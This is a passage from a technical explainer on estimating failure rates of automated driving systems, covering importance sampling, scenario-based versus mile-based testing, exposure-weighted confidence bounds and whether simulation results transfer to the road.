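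Testers usually choose *g* with the help of a surrogate, a simple driving model that stands in for the ADS and indicates which situations are dangerous. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced this problem by using a surrogate that drove more cautiously than the system under test. The surrogate missed some situations in which that system crashed, and the estimate failed to converge to the true crash rate. When they combined three surrogates with different driving styles, the estimates were correct for all three systems they tested and required 27 to 36 times fewer tests than in natural traffic. When they adjusted the combination to each system, they needed 43 to 46 times fewer.

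They could recognise the wrong estimate because they had also run about 120 million tests of that system in simulated natural traffic. A developer who uses importance sampling to avoid such a run has no such result to check the estimate against. Testing with several different surrogates and keeping a good share of natural cases in *g* are therefore sensible precautions.

An error in the natural distribution *f* is harder to correct. If gaps of 5 to 10 metres make up 4 per cent of cut-ins instead of 2, the failure probability in the example is 2 per cent, and no amount of simulation would reveal the mistake. The data are sparsest where failures are likely. Among 11,701 recorded cut-ins, a kind that makes up one in 10,000 should appear about once. A single recorded case is compatible with a true frequency nearly six times higher or 40 times lower than the recorded one. A fitted curve hides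 this uncertainty because its shape in the tail depends mostly on the formula the team chose.

Warner and colleagues varied the error in the truck's perceived position of the other vehicle without measuring *f*. They took the size of the error from an assumed specification, a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2 per cent of the distance ahead. They argue that a real sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe. But they draw a new error at each moment, while a real sensor may place a car too far away for a whole second. Errors that are each within the specification could then form a pattern that is almost impossible under the assumed distribution.

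### Failures from a search and passes on a grid

The truck planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs with randomly drawn errors. This supports a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that it fails in fewer than about 0.15 per cent of such runs. Warner and colleagues then used two search methods on the same cut-in. The first, adaptive stress testing, trains a program to add errors that cause a collision and rewards it for choosing likely ones. It produced collisions in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. The second, which repeatedly learns from the most dangerous runs so far, produced them in about 3 per cent.

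Both percentages measure how good each search was at finding collisions, not how likely the truck is to fail, and a longer search would have given different figures. To calculate a failure probability from such results, the team would have to weight the runs, which requires knowing how likely the search was to choose each one. Many search programs don't provide that number.

Counting the failures doesn't help either, because a search often finds the same one repeatedly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only four were distinct. The others differed only in objects that shouldn't affect how the vehicle drives. The failures may also be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists biases in behaviour, motion and distribution among the limitations of existing simulations of dangerous traffic.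 The search did give Warner and colleagues something to repair, which the 2,000 random runs had not.

A grid has the opposite weakness, because the failure rate it gives depends on where the team places it. Without the perception fault, the ADS crashes in 1 per cent of real cut-ins, but it passes all seven tests at the evenly spaced gaps from the section on coverage, which start at 8 metres. If the team had started at 7 metres, the ADS would have failed one test in seven, or 14 per cent.

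### Between the tested points

People who rely on a grid usually assume that behaviour is smooth, so an ADS that passes one test will also pass similar ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They surround each passed test with a neighbourhood in which they expect the ADS to pass too, and use smaller neighbourhoods for harder tests. They then use these neighbourhoods to calculate how many tests they need for a chosen level of confidence.

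For cut-ins, this gave 36 tests at a confidence level of 95 per cent. Autoware.Universe ran each test three times and never collided. If the testers had drawn 36 cut-ins at random from natural traffic, the same result would show only that the failure probability was below about 8 per cent. Almost all of the additional confidence comes from the neighbourhoods, where Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure to zero for this example. They do not present this test as an estimate of a crash rate.

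They also leave out "trivial" cut-ins, which require little or no reaction. But such a cut-in can end in a crash if the ADS fails to notice the other car, and a study they cite found that more than 90 per cent of automated vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Some evidence suggests that behaviour is smooth. When Warner and colleagues moved the truck's cut-in 5 metres closer or farther away, the errors that their program had learned to add still caused a collision in all 200 runs. Failures can therefore extend over a range of similar scenarios, and passes presumably can too.

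But Liu and colleagues also found a fault in Autoware.Universe that contradicts the assumption. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, the ADS planned a new path, ran into a software error and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions, so a grid could easily have missed it. The developers have since fixed the fault. An ADS often has to choose between distinct plans, such as braking or changing lanes, so a small change in the traffic can change its plan.

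An ADS that passes a test once may fail the same test when it is repeated. In the tests of unprotected left turns, which cross oncoming traffic, 2.56 per cent of runs ended in a collision, which corresponds to 7 of 273. Each test was run three times, and seven is not a multiple of three, so at least one test must have ended in a collision on some runs but not on others.

Smoothness is easier to defend for a narrow physical claim. If the ADS detects the other car in time and always responds by braking, a longer gap at the same speeds makes the task easier. A pass at 8 metres is then good evidence that the ADS would also pass at 10 metres, but it is no evidence about 7 metres or about faults in perception.

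### Finding faults or estimating reliability

The team has to decide whether it is testing to find faults, which software engineers call debug testing, or to measure reliability, which they call acceptance testing. Zhao and colleagues compare how well scenario-based and mile-based testing find faults, using a model in which a single fault causes a failure with probability *q* in each randomly drawn scenario. They assume that if a test reveals the fault, engineers repair it completely and introduce no new one.

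In mile-based testing, the vehicle meets *t* random scenarios, as it would in ordinary driving. The fault survives if none of them triggers it, so the expected failure probability afterwards is

*q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ.

In scenario-based testing, the team runs *tᵢ* tests of each scenario type *i*, and each of these has a probability *dᵢ* of revealing the fault. The expected failure probability afterwards is

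*q* × ∏(1 − *dᵢ*)^*tᵢ*,

where ∏ means that the terms for all types are multiplied together.

If the fault is equally easy to find in every type of scenario, scenario-based testing produces a safer system than random testing whenever a chosen test is more likely to reveal the fault (probability *d*) than a random one (probability *q*). Suppose *q* is one in 10,000 and the team runs 10,000 tests. If the tests are random, there is a 37 per cent chance that all of them miss the fault. That chance falls below 1 per cent if each chosen test is five times as likely as a random one to reveal it. It rises to 82 per cent if each chosen test is only a fifth as likely, perhaps because the team concentrated on unusual hazards and the fault occurs in ordinary traffic.

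The comparison changes if the fault affects only one scenario type. Suppose the team divides its 10,000 tests equally among 50 types and draws the tests within each type as they occur on the road:

| How common the faulty type is on the road | Fault survives mile-based testing | Fault survives scenario-based testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of scenarios | 37% | 2% |
| 2% of scenarios | 37% | 37% |
| 20% of scenarios | 37% | 90% |

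Each type receives 200 tests. For the rare type, that is four times as many as it would receive in random driving, and a larger share of its scenarios trigger the fault. The common type would receive about 2,000 tests in random driving, so testing all types equally wastes most of the effort elsewhere. The methods are equal when the faulty type makes up one scenario in 50, the same share as its tests. (The paper's last sentence on the common type has the result the wrong way round, but its inequality is clear.)

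A team can improve on these figures by searching for failures within each type. To match mile-based testing on the common type, the team's tests would have to trigger the fault ten times as often as randomly drawn tests. The model also assumes perfect repairs and a single fault, while a real ADS has many. It therefore cannot show which method is better for a particular vehicle, but it rules out the claim that carefully chosen scenarios always lead to a safer system.

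The team can serve the two purposes in order, first searching for failures with whatever method finds the most and repairing the faults that cause them. It can then stop changing the software and draw a new sample of cut-ins, either in their natural proportions or with known weights. Only this last set of runs estimates the failure probability of the version that will go on the road. If these runs reveal another fault and the engineers repair it, they need a new sample for the new version.

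## Combining scenario results into a claim about the whole domain

Once the team has done this for every scenario type in its catalogue, it has a failure probability for each, such as cut-ins or cars braking ahead. A claim about the whole ODD needs a single figure. Pooling the test results would not give a valid one, because the team chose how many tests of each type to run, and that choice does not reflect how often the vehicle will meet each type on the road.

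### The sum over scenario types

The figure the team wants is the probability of failure per scenario. Zhao and colleagues define it as the chance that the ADS fails in one concrete scenario drawn at random from the operational profile:

*θ* = ∫ *I*(*x*) *Op*(*x*) d*x*.

Here *x* is a concrete scenario, *Op*(*x*) is its probability density in actual use, and *I*(*x*) is 1 if the ADS fails in *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The integral covers every scenario in the ODD.

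Nobody can find *I*(*x*) for every *x*, so the team sorts the scenarios into types in such a way that each scenario belongs to exactly one. Any failure is then a failure in one type and no other, which means the team can add the probabilities. The chance of meeting type *i* and failing in it is *pᵢ*, the type's share of all scenarios, multiplied by *θᵢ*, the failure probability within the type. The total is

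*θ* = Σ *pᵢθᵢ*,

where the shares add up to 1. Statisticians call this the law of total probability. The first section used one term of it when cut-ins, at 2 per cent of scenarios and one failure in 10,000, contributed two failures per million.

The team estimates each type's failure probability from tests of that type. Myers and Saigol point out that these tests must be representative of real traffic within the type. If the team has used importance sampling instead, it uses the weighted estimate as the type's failure probability. The team can choose how many tests of each type to run, because the shares determine how much each type counts in the combined result.

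The shares have to come from recorded traffic that includes uneventful cases as well as crashes. Ali, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis*, looked for turns at intersections in ten years of American crash records and in a study that had recorded over 34 million miles of everyday driving. Turns accounted for 13.3 per cent of vehicles in fatal crashes, 27.3 per cent of vehicles in other crashes reported to the police, and 12.7 per cent of near-crashes in the driving study. None of these percentages is the share that the formula needs, because a type's share of crashes depends on how badly human drivers cope with it as well as how often it occurs. If cut-ins make up 2 per cent of scenarios and humans crash in them five times as often as on average, they make up 10 per cent of crashes, and a team that used 10 per cent as the weight would give them five times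 the correct weight. In the driving study, where uneventful turns could be counted too, Ali and colleagues' software found more than 2.1 million turns.

A rate "per scenario" also depends on where one scenario ends and the next begins. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a trip would be a better unit. To compare the rate with crash statistics, the team can multiply *θ* by the number of scenarios per hour.

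### The same pass rate, 900 times the failure rate

In this invented example, an ODD has four scenario types. Systems A and B each go through 1,000 tests of each type, sampled within the type to match how the scenarios occur on the road.

| Scenario type | Share of scenarios | Failures of A | Failures of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car at steady speed | 0.90 | 10 | 0 |
| The car ahead brakes | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
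| Cut-in | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Object in the lane | 0.001 | 0 | 10 |
| **Estimated failure probability** | | **0.009** | **0.00001** |

Teams A and B can both report 100 per cent coverage of the scenario types and a pass rate of 99.75 per cent. But A's failures are in the type that makes up 90 per cent of its driving, so its estimated failure rate per scenario is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. B's failures are in a type that makes up only 0.1 per cent of its driving, so its estimated rate is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. At 30 scenarios an hour, A would fail about once every four hours and B about once every 3,300 hours.

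A team can also raise its pass rate without improving the system. If A's developer runs another 10,000 cut-in tests and A passes them all, the pass rate rises to 99.93 per cent but the estimate stays at 0.009.

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested automated vehicles. In partition testing, they divide a program's possible inputs into classes and try one or a few from each, much as scenario-based testing does with an ODD. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared this method with random tests that mimic how people use the program. They found that passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. This bound depends on treating the 100 tests as roughly equivalent to random ones. If a single class accounts for 90 per cent of use, one pass in that class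 is hardly any evidence, and the 95 per cent upper bound on the overall failure probability is 0.86.

One test per class would be enough if either every input in the class failed or none did. Engineers can't assume this, and if they could prove it for every class, they would have proved the program correct and would not need the tests. In steady following, for example, A failed 10 tests and passed 990, so results can differ within a single scenario type.

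Hamlet and Taylor also simulated how often each method finds at least one failure. Partition testing did clearly better only when its classes singled out inputs that were likely to fail. They therefore recommend it for debugging, and consider it the only way to look for catastrophic failures that are too rare to appear in random tests. But they warn against using the same tests to decide on a release. Once engineers have repaired the faults that tests exposed, passing those tests again shows mainly that the repairs worked.

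### How large the failure rate could still be

The figures so far are best estimates. Suppose a third system passes all 4,000 tests. Its estimated failure probability is zero, which isn't credible, so the team needs an upper bound.

A simple way to bound the failure probability in all four types at once is to split the 5 per cent allowance for error equally among them. A system that failed in 0.44 per cent of the scenarios of one type would pass all 1,000 tests only about 1.25 per cent of the time. The team can therefore say, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.0044 in every type. The failure probability for the whole ODD is a weighted average of the four, so the same bound applies to it.

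The bound is safe but looser than it has to be, because it allows for bad luck in all four types together. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derived a tighter one for the software that shuts down nuclear reactors, where the types are kinds of plant incident. With no failures in *nᵢ* tests of each type, and *α* as the allowance for error,

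*θ* ≤ ln(1/*α*) × max(*pᵢ*/*nᵢ*).

The scenario type with the largest share of the operational profile per test sets the bound. Here that is steady following, which gives 3.0 × 0.90/1,000, or 0.0027. Most of the tests in the three less common types do not lower this bound. If the team had drawn its 4,000 tests at random from the operational profile, the bound would have been 0.00075.

This affects B's result too. Its 1,000 clean tests of steady following can't exclude a failure probability of 0.003 there, which would contribute 0.0027 to the total, or 270 times B's whole estimate. By the simple method, the upper bounds are about 0.018 for A and 0.0044 for B, so the rates that the two teams can rule out differ by only a factor of four, although their estimates differ by a factor of 900.

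To support the first section's domain-wide claim of one failure in 100,000 scenarios, a system would have to pass about 300,000 tests without a failure, 270,000 of them in steady following. Developers tend to consider steady-following tests a waste of time, and Myers and Saigol say that testing a similar case, driving on an empty road, will mostly be uninformative. Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, disagree with teams that test only critical situations, because a situation that is routine for one system can be critical for another with a different design. All ten of system A's failures occurred in routine scenarios, so its developer would have missed them by leaving those scenarios out.

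The four types in the catalogue may also not cover every encounter. If 1 per cent of encounters fall outside them, and the team knows nothing about how its ADS handles these, it has to allow for a failure in every one. The bound then becomes 0.99 × 0.0044 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0144. More tests in the four known types can't bring it below 0.01. To go lower, the team would have to reduce the unseen share, which Good-Turing methods can estimate, or find evidence about how the ADS handles unfamiliar encounters.

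### A worked example with recorded traffic

The fullest published example of the calculation comes from de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the scenarios in the ODD and sort them into types.
2. Estimate the exposure to each type, as the expected number of encounters per hour.
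3. Simulate how the system responds in those scenarios.
4. Calculate the probability of a harmful event, such as a collision.
5. Calculate the probability of an injury.
6. Multiply the exposure by the probability of an injury to get the risk per hour.

The result is one term of the sum above, with hourly rates in place of shares and injuries in place of failures.

They applied it to adaptive cruise control, which is not an ADS, so a human steers and supervises. The simulated human takes over after a collision warning, with an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds, or when a vehicle ahead is in view and the car is closing on it at 15 m/s.

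The researchers estimated exposure from 63 hours of data recorded by a car with three radars and a camera. Twenty experienced drivers had each driven the same 50-kilometre route six times, on urban roads, rural roads and motorways. Software found 1,300 cases of a leading car slowing down, 297 cut-ins and 291 approaches to a slower vehicle. The researchers fitted a distribution to the speeds, gaps and decelerations of each type of scenario and ran 10,000 simulations with values drawn from it. They then used importance sampling to concentrate further runs around the 200 most critical cases. To convert impact speed into the probability of at least a moderate injury, they used a model based on 1,406 real rear-end crashes.

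| Scenario type | Encounters per hour | Hours per injury crash, with the human as backup | Hours per injury crash, without the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading car slows down | 20.6 | 175,000 | 4,300 |
| Cut-in | 4.71 | 57,000 | about 57,000 |
| Approach to a slower vehicle | 4.62 | 1.3 billion | 10,000 |

The last column is their exposures multiplied by the injury probabilities they found in simulations without the human driver. With the driver included, the three scenario types together produce one injury crash in about 43,000 hours. Cut-ins account for three-quarters of that risk, although they are less than a quarter as common as a leading car slowing down. The simulated driver can hardly ever help in a cut-in because it happens so fast.

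Without the human, the total crash rate rises to one in about 2,900 hours. Cut-ins then account for only 5 per cent of the total, although they are no safer than before. The figure of 1.3 billion hours for slower vehicles is due almost entirely to the simulated driver, and it is very uncertain because its standard error is nearly as large as the estimate. A developer of a Level 4 system can use the method, but the ranking of scenario types would be a poor guide to where an ADS without a human backup needs improvement.

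De Gelder and colleagues also tested a common assumption about exposure, that encounters happen independently and at a constant rate. The number per hour would then follow a Poisson distribution. They rejected this for all three types of encounter (*p* < 0.001), and suggest that the rate depends on factors such as the road, the driver and the time of day. Under the Poisson assumption, 297 cut-ins would give the hourly rate to within about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The real uncertainty is presumably larger, even for this one route. The recordings also cover only daytime driving in good weather.

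Three scenario types also fall far short of covering a whole ODD. De Gelder and colleagues mention an existing list of 67 scenario types as a possible starting point and expect a complex ODD to need more.

### Conditions that go together

The same study shows that a change in conditions can affect the risk in some scenarios much more than in others. The researchers limited the car's braking to 3 m/s², as might happen on a slippery road. The risk when a leading car slows down rose about fiftyfold, while the risk in cut-ins stayed at the same order of magnitude. In another set of simulations, they limited the human's view to 60 metres and left the radar unaffected, as in fog. This made no difference in those two scenarios, because the dangerous cars were already within that distance. It greatly increased the risk when approaching a slower vehicle, since the human was less likely to notice it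 in time.

These are the risks when the road is slippery or the view is poor. They don't include how often that happens, as Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. If braking is limited for 1 per cent of driving time and leading cars slow down just as often then as at other times, the average risk in this scenario type rises to about 1.5 times the original. If they slow down three times as often on slippery roads, it rises to about 2.5 times the original. De Gelder and colleagues accept that multiplying by the frequency of the condition is valid only if the condition and the scenario type are independent, and that this may be hard to justify.

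Putze and colleagues give the example of a lorry with plates of ice on its roof. The ADS's sensors have a limited ability to detect the ice, so the automated vehicle may follow too closely. Ice on lorries and ice on roads both occur with frost. If each is present for 1 per cent of the driving time, a team that treats them as independent would expect both together in one hour out of 10,000, but they would occur together in one hour out of 100 if they always coincided.

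Scenario types can overlap as well. A car may cut in and then brake, which puts the same event under two headings. De Gelder and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the overlap:

Risk(*C*₁ or *C*₂) = Risk(*C*₁) + Risk(*C*₂) − Risk(*C*₁ and *C*₂).

If the overlap is hard to measure, the team can leave it out, and the plain sum is then an upper bound. Op den Camp and colleagues recommend this for the total risk, as long as the types cover the whole ODD and the team also counts situations in which the ADS unintentionally leaves its ODD.

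But the bound holds only if the tests of at least one of the two types include the overlapping cases. In the cruise control simulations, a car that cuts in keeps a constant speed, and a leading car that slows down starts from a comfortable following distance. Neither set of simulations includes a car that cuts in closely and then brakes hard, so the sum of the two risks does not bound the risk from that case. Making the overlap a separate type is safer, and Hamlet and Taylor turn overlapping classes into a proper partition in the same way.

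### When the exposure is wrong or changes

An error in a type's share affects the estimate in proportion to that type's contribution. If objects in the lane are ten times as common as B's developer thought, B's estimate rises tenfold, to 0.0001. The same mistake would barely change A's estimate. The shares of rare types are also the hardest to estimate. In 10,000 recorded scenarios, a type with a share of 0.001 should appear about ten times, and a count of ten is compatible with a true share between roughly 0.0005 and 0.002.

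Uncertainty about how often a condition occurs adds to uncertainty about how often the system fails in it. Betschinske and colleagues describe the rule in ISO 21448 for combining the two. If a team has a 95 per cent confidence bound for each, the product of the bounds has only 90 per cent confidence. A team that wants 95 per cent for the product could use 97.5 per cent for each.

Exposure also shifts after testing, for example because of new roads or roadworks. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula can be used to plan for this. The next table compares three ways to distribute tests among the four types, listed in the same order as in the earlier table, for a system that passes every test. In the last column, objects in the lane have become ten times as common, and steady following makes up a correspondingly smaller share of exposure.

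| Tests of each type | 95% bound with the expected shares | 95% bound after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
| 3,600, 320, 76, 4 | 0.00075 | 0.0053 |
| 3,600, 320, 76, 40 | 0.00075 | 0.00075 |

Running tests in proportion to the expected shares gives the lowest bound if those shares are right. But with only four tests of objects in the lane, the bound is about seven times as high after the shares change. Adding 36 tests of that type removes the problem. Since extra tests of rare types take so little effort, a team that is unsure of its exposure data has little reason to run only a handful.

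The shares can also stay the same while the scenarios within a type change. Op den Camp and colleagues compared cut-ins on Dutch and German roads. They recorded 2,195 in about 35,000 kilometres in the Netherlands and 161 in about 2,500 kilometres in Germany, a little over six per 100 kilometres in both countries. But the most common gap at the start of the lane change was 0.65 seconds of driving in the Netherlands and 0.85 seconds in Germany, or 20 and 26 metres at 110 km/h. A developer who used a Dutch failure probability in Germany would have the right exposure but possibly the wrong *θᵢ*. Op den Camp and colleagues warn that 161 cut-ins are too few for firm conclusions about the difference.

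### A system that changes what it meets

Putze and colleagues argue that exposure to a scenario type depends on the ADS, whereas everything above treats it as a property of the traffic. The experienced human drivers in de Gelder and colleagues' data met 4.71 cut-ins per hour on one route. An ADS that left longer gaps on the same route would probably meet more cut-ins, though each might be less dangerous. One that braked suddenly for shadows would cause close calls with the cars behind it that hardly occur in recordings of human driving.

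This can undo what looks like a clear improvement. Suppose an old version of an ADS fails in one in 1,000 difficult scenarios and one in 100,000 easy ones, and a new version fails half as often in both. If difficult scenarios make up 1 per cent of those the old version meets, its overall failure probability is about 20 per million. If the new version's driving raises that share to 5 per cent, its overall failure probability is about 30 per million, even though it fails less often in each type of scenario.

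Simulations could in principle reproduce this effect if the other drivers in them reacted realistically to the ADS. In the cruise control study, the leading car follows a fixed speed profile and so doesn't react at all. Without realistic reactions, the team has to measure exposure while the ADS itself is driving, and again after any update that changes its driving style. Betschinske and colleagues see the same difficulty in reusing probabilities from an earlier system, and know of no established method for adjusting them.

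### What a team can claim without knowing the exposure

A team with no usable exposure data can't give a best estimate of *θ*, but it can still give an upper bound, because a weighted average is never larger than its largest component. If the ADS passes 1,000 tests in each of the four types, Bishop and Povyakalo's method gives a 95 per cent bound of 0.0030 whatever the shares are, which is only slightly worse than 0.0027. The catalogue still has to cover everything the vehicle meets, and the tests have to represent real traffic within each type. The simple method gives a bound of about 0.02 for both A and B, and without the shares nobody can tell from these tests which system is better.

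Rough limits on the shares are often enough to do better. A developer may not know how common objects in the lane are but may be confident that they make up less than 1 per cent of scenarios. To meet a target of one failure in 100,000, it would then need 3,000 failure-free tests of that type, compared with 300 if the share were known to be 0.1 per cent. The extra 2,700 tests are few compared with the 270,000 tests of steady following.

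Claims about a single scenario type, such as "fails in fewer than one in 300 cut-ins, as drivers make them on Dutch motorways", also do not depend on the shares of the different types. If one version of an ADS fails less often than another in every type, it is safer whatever the shares are, provided that both versions would meet the same traffic.

The developer can also work backwards from its claim to find the highest exposure at which the claim still holds. B failed in one in 100 encounters with an object in the lane. If that rate is accurate, these encounters will cause no more than one failure per 100,000 scenarios as long as they make up no more than one scenario in 1,000. The developer can write that limit down before the launch and later compare it with the share of such encounters that the fleet records.

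## Whether simulation and test-track results hold on the road

The sum over scenario types uses failure probabilities on the road, but most of the runs behind those probabilities would take place in a simulator. A simulated run shows what the ADS does with simulated sensor data, in a simulated car, among simulated drivers. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the difference between simulation and the road can mislead a team. If the simulation is easier than the road, real failures don't show up and the team becomes falsely confident, and if it is harder, the team spends time on failures that would never happen on the road.

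### Sensors, brakes and timing

A simulator has to produce the images that the vehicle's cameras would have recorded. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets in three dimensions and renders them from new positions. They tested two published driving programs, UniAD and VAD, on real camera images and on images rendered from the same places, and scored how well each program detected other road users on a scale from 0 to 1. UniAD's score fell from 0.380 on real images to 0.265 on rendered ones, and VAD's fell from 0.202 to 0.170. When the images were rendered from 3 metres to the side of the recorded path, the scores fell further, to 0.242 and 0.149. The six other rendering methods they tested all gave lower scores.

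Even small errors in the vehicle model can matter. The ADS in the earlier cut-in example needs a gap of about 7.5 metres and crashes in about 1 per cent of cut-ins. If the simulated system reacts a tenth of a second too early, it needs only 6.9 metres. A cut-in at 7.2 metres then passes in simulation but ends in a crash on the road, and the simulated failure probability is 0.77 per cent. If instead the simulation assumes braking of 8 m/s² but the real brakes manage only 6 m/s², the true failure probability is 1.25 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent in simulation.

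### Traffic that follows a recording

The simplest way to simulate other drivers is log replay. Engineers put the ADS in place of a recorded car, and all the other vehicles repeat what they did in the recording. This works as long as the ADS drives as the recorded driver did. If the ADS slows down earlier, the car behind doesn't react and runs into it.

Li and colleagues measured how simulated traffic behaviour affects collision counts by running four driving programs through 656 episodes twice, once with log replay and once with vehicles that brake when something blocks their path. Collisions that were not the program's fault occurred in 195 episodes with replay and in 9 with reactive traffic. Almost all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6 per cent followed hard braking by the vehicle under test. Collisions that were the program's fault rose from 113 with replay to 139 with reactive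 traffic. This difference is within the range of chance, although Li and colleagues present it in their abstract as evidence that replay under-counts such collisions.

Simulating reactive traffic adds an assumption about how other drivers react. *Apollo World* (2026) reports that reactive vehicles raised the share of ordinary scenarios without a collision from 92.3 to 98.9 per cent. But in a set of dense traffic situations, it also reports collision rates of 2.1 per cent with the most conservative drivers, 3.8 per cent with the default ones and 15.6 per cent with the most aggressive. Changing the driver setting alone can therefore change the collision rate sevenfold, and only data on how people drive around an ADS can show which setting is right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their own reactive traffic matches real driving.

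### What a test track changes

A track test has real sensors, brakes and tyres, but the traffic is staged. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues put Waymo's Level 4 system through track tests that Euro NCAP, a European car-rating programme, and NHTSA, the American road safety agency, had designed for driver-assistance systems. The other road users were dummies and a soft imitation car that a vehicle can hit without damage.

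In one test, a child dummy runs out from behind two parked cars. Waymo's system detected the dummy before it went behind the cars and slowed down, so the emergency never developed. The testers added two more vehicles and put objects underneath them to block the view. They also covered the track's signs and deleted a side road and a stop sign from the system's map, because the system would otherwise have slowed for the junction. In a cut-in test, they shortened the distance from 7.5 to 3 metres. The system avoided contact in every run.

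These runs are good evidence that the system can brake for a dummy that appears suddenly, but poor evidence of how often it would hit a child on a real street, because the testers had to disable some of the cautious behavior that normally keeps it out of such situations. The researchers all worked for Waymo, but the changes they had to make support their argument that these protocols don't suit an ADS.

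Track tests also cover a narrow range of conditions. The protocols require a smooth, level surface with good grip, so a pass doesn't show that the vehicle would perform as well on a wet or worn road. The targets follow prescribed movements, much like cars in a replayed log, and don't hesitate or swerve as a person might. The number of runs is also limited. Even 100 runs without a failure, with conditions sampled as they occur in traffic, would show only that the failure probability in that scenario is below about 3 per cent.

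### Looking real, matching single tests and matching failure rates

People call a simulator "realistic" for three reasons, none of which guarantees the others. Its images and traffic may resemble recordings, it may give the same result as the road in each individual test, or it may give the same failure rate as the road over many tests.

Li and colleagues' results show that more realistic simulated images do not always change how well a driving model detects road users. On a measure of image realism where lower scores mean a closer match to real photographs, their simulator scored 16.9 and an older method, OmniRe, scored 47.2. UniAD detected road users almost equally well with both (0.265 and 0.263), while VAD did much better with the more realistic images (0.170 against 0.107). A closer match to real data does not guarantee better simulated drivers either. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) compares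 traffic models and finds that some reproduce recorded driving more closely than others but cause more collisions when the ADS departs from the recording.

A matching failure rate can conceal completely different failures. Suppose a team runs the same 10,000 scenarios on the road and in a simulator, with these invented results:

| Conditions | Scenarios | Failures on the road | Failures in the simulator |
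|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 9,000 | 0 | 90 |
| Rain | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **100** | **100** |

The failure rate is 1 per cent both in simulation and on the road. But if engineers repair whatever caused the 90 dry failures, the simulated rate falls to 0.1 per cent while the road rate stays at 1 per cent. If the vehicle moves to a city where 30 per cent of scenarios involve rain, the road rate rises to 3 per cent while the simulated rate stays at 1 per cent.

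Comparing the results test by test would expose the problem, as long as the team looks beyond the overall agreement rate. Even if all 10 simulated failures in rain also occurred on the road, the simulator would have missed 90 of the 100 real failures. The two sets of results would still agree in 98.2 per cent of scenarios, and a simulator in which the ADS never failed would agree with the road results in 99 per cent. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting separately how often the ADS passes in simulation but fails in reality, and how often the reverse happens.

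### Risk estimation fidelity

Zhao and colleagues propose a test for matching failure rates, which they call risk estimation fidelity. Let *θ̂*ᵣ be the failure probability estimated from road scenarios and *θ̂*ₛ the one estimated from simulated scenarios. The simulator meets the standard if

Pr(|*θ̂*ₛ − *θ̂*ᵣ| < *ε*) > 1 − *α*,

where *ε* is the largest difference the team will tolerate and 1 − *α* is the confidence it wants. The difference between the estimates has three parts:

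*θ̂*ₛ − *θ̂*ᵣ = (*θ̂*ₛ − *θ*ₛ) + (*θ*ₛ − *θ*ᵣ) + (*θ*ᵣ − *θ̂*ᵣ).

Here *θ*ₛ and *θ*ᵣ are the true failure probabilities in the simulator and on the road. The first bracket is the sampling error in simulation, which shrinks with more simulated runs, and the last is the sampling error on the road, which shrinks with more driving. The middle bracket is the simulator's bias, which the team can reduce only by improving the simulator, not by adding runs.

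In their worked example, a "failure" is a near miss. The team records 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4 per cent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, a rate of 2.25 per cent. It wants 95 per cent confidence that the estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The variances of the two estimates are

0.034 × 0.966 / 500 = 0.0000657 and 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000 = 0.0000110,

so the standard deviation of the difference is √0.0000767, or about 0.0088. The observed difference is −0.0115. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has 83 per cent of its probability between −0.02 and 0.02, which is less than 95 per cent, so the simulator fails.

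Zhao and colleagues then double the simulated runs to 4,000, with 102 near misses. The probability rises to 91 per cent, which is still too low. These calculations are correct, but the probability rises almost entirely because the simulated near-miss rate increased from 2.25 to 2.55 per cent. If the rate had stayed the same, doubling the runs would have given only 84 per cent, and no number of simulated runs would have given more than about 85 per cent, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios.

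After the team improves the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, and the probability is 95.1 per cent. The simulator barely passes, and the tolerance is more than half the road rate. A team that keeps adjusting a simulator until it matches the same 17 near misses may also be fitting it to chance features of that sample. A fresh set of road scenarios would be a fairer test, and Zhao and colleagues recommend checking again as the deployed fleet collects data.

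The team finally runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtains a near-miss rate of 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.69 to 2.98. This interval applies only to the simulator. To apply it to the road, the team would have to add at least the tolerated 2 percentage points, which raises the upper limit to about 5 per cent. The 500 road scenarios alone already gave that limit, so the simulated runs add almost nothing to the claim about the road. They would add something if the team had independent grounds to trust the simulator. Zhao and colleagues suggest using evidence about its physical models and how its developers built it.

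### When failures are rare

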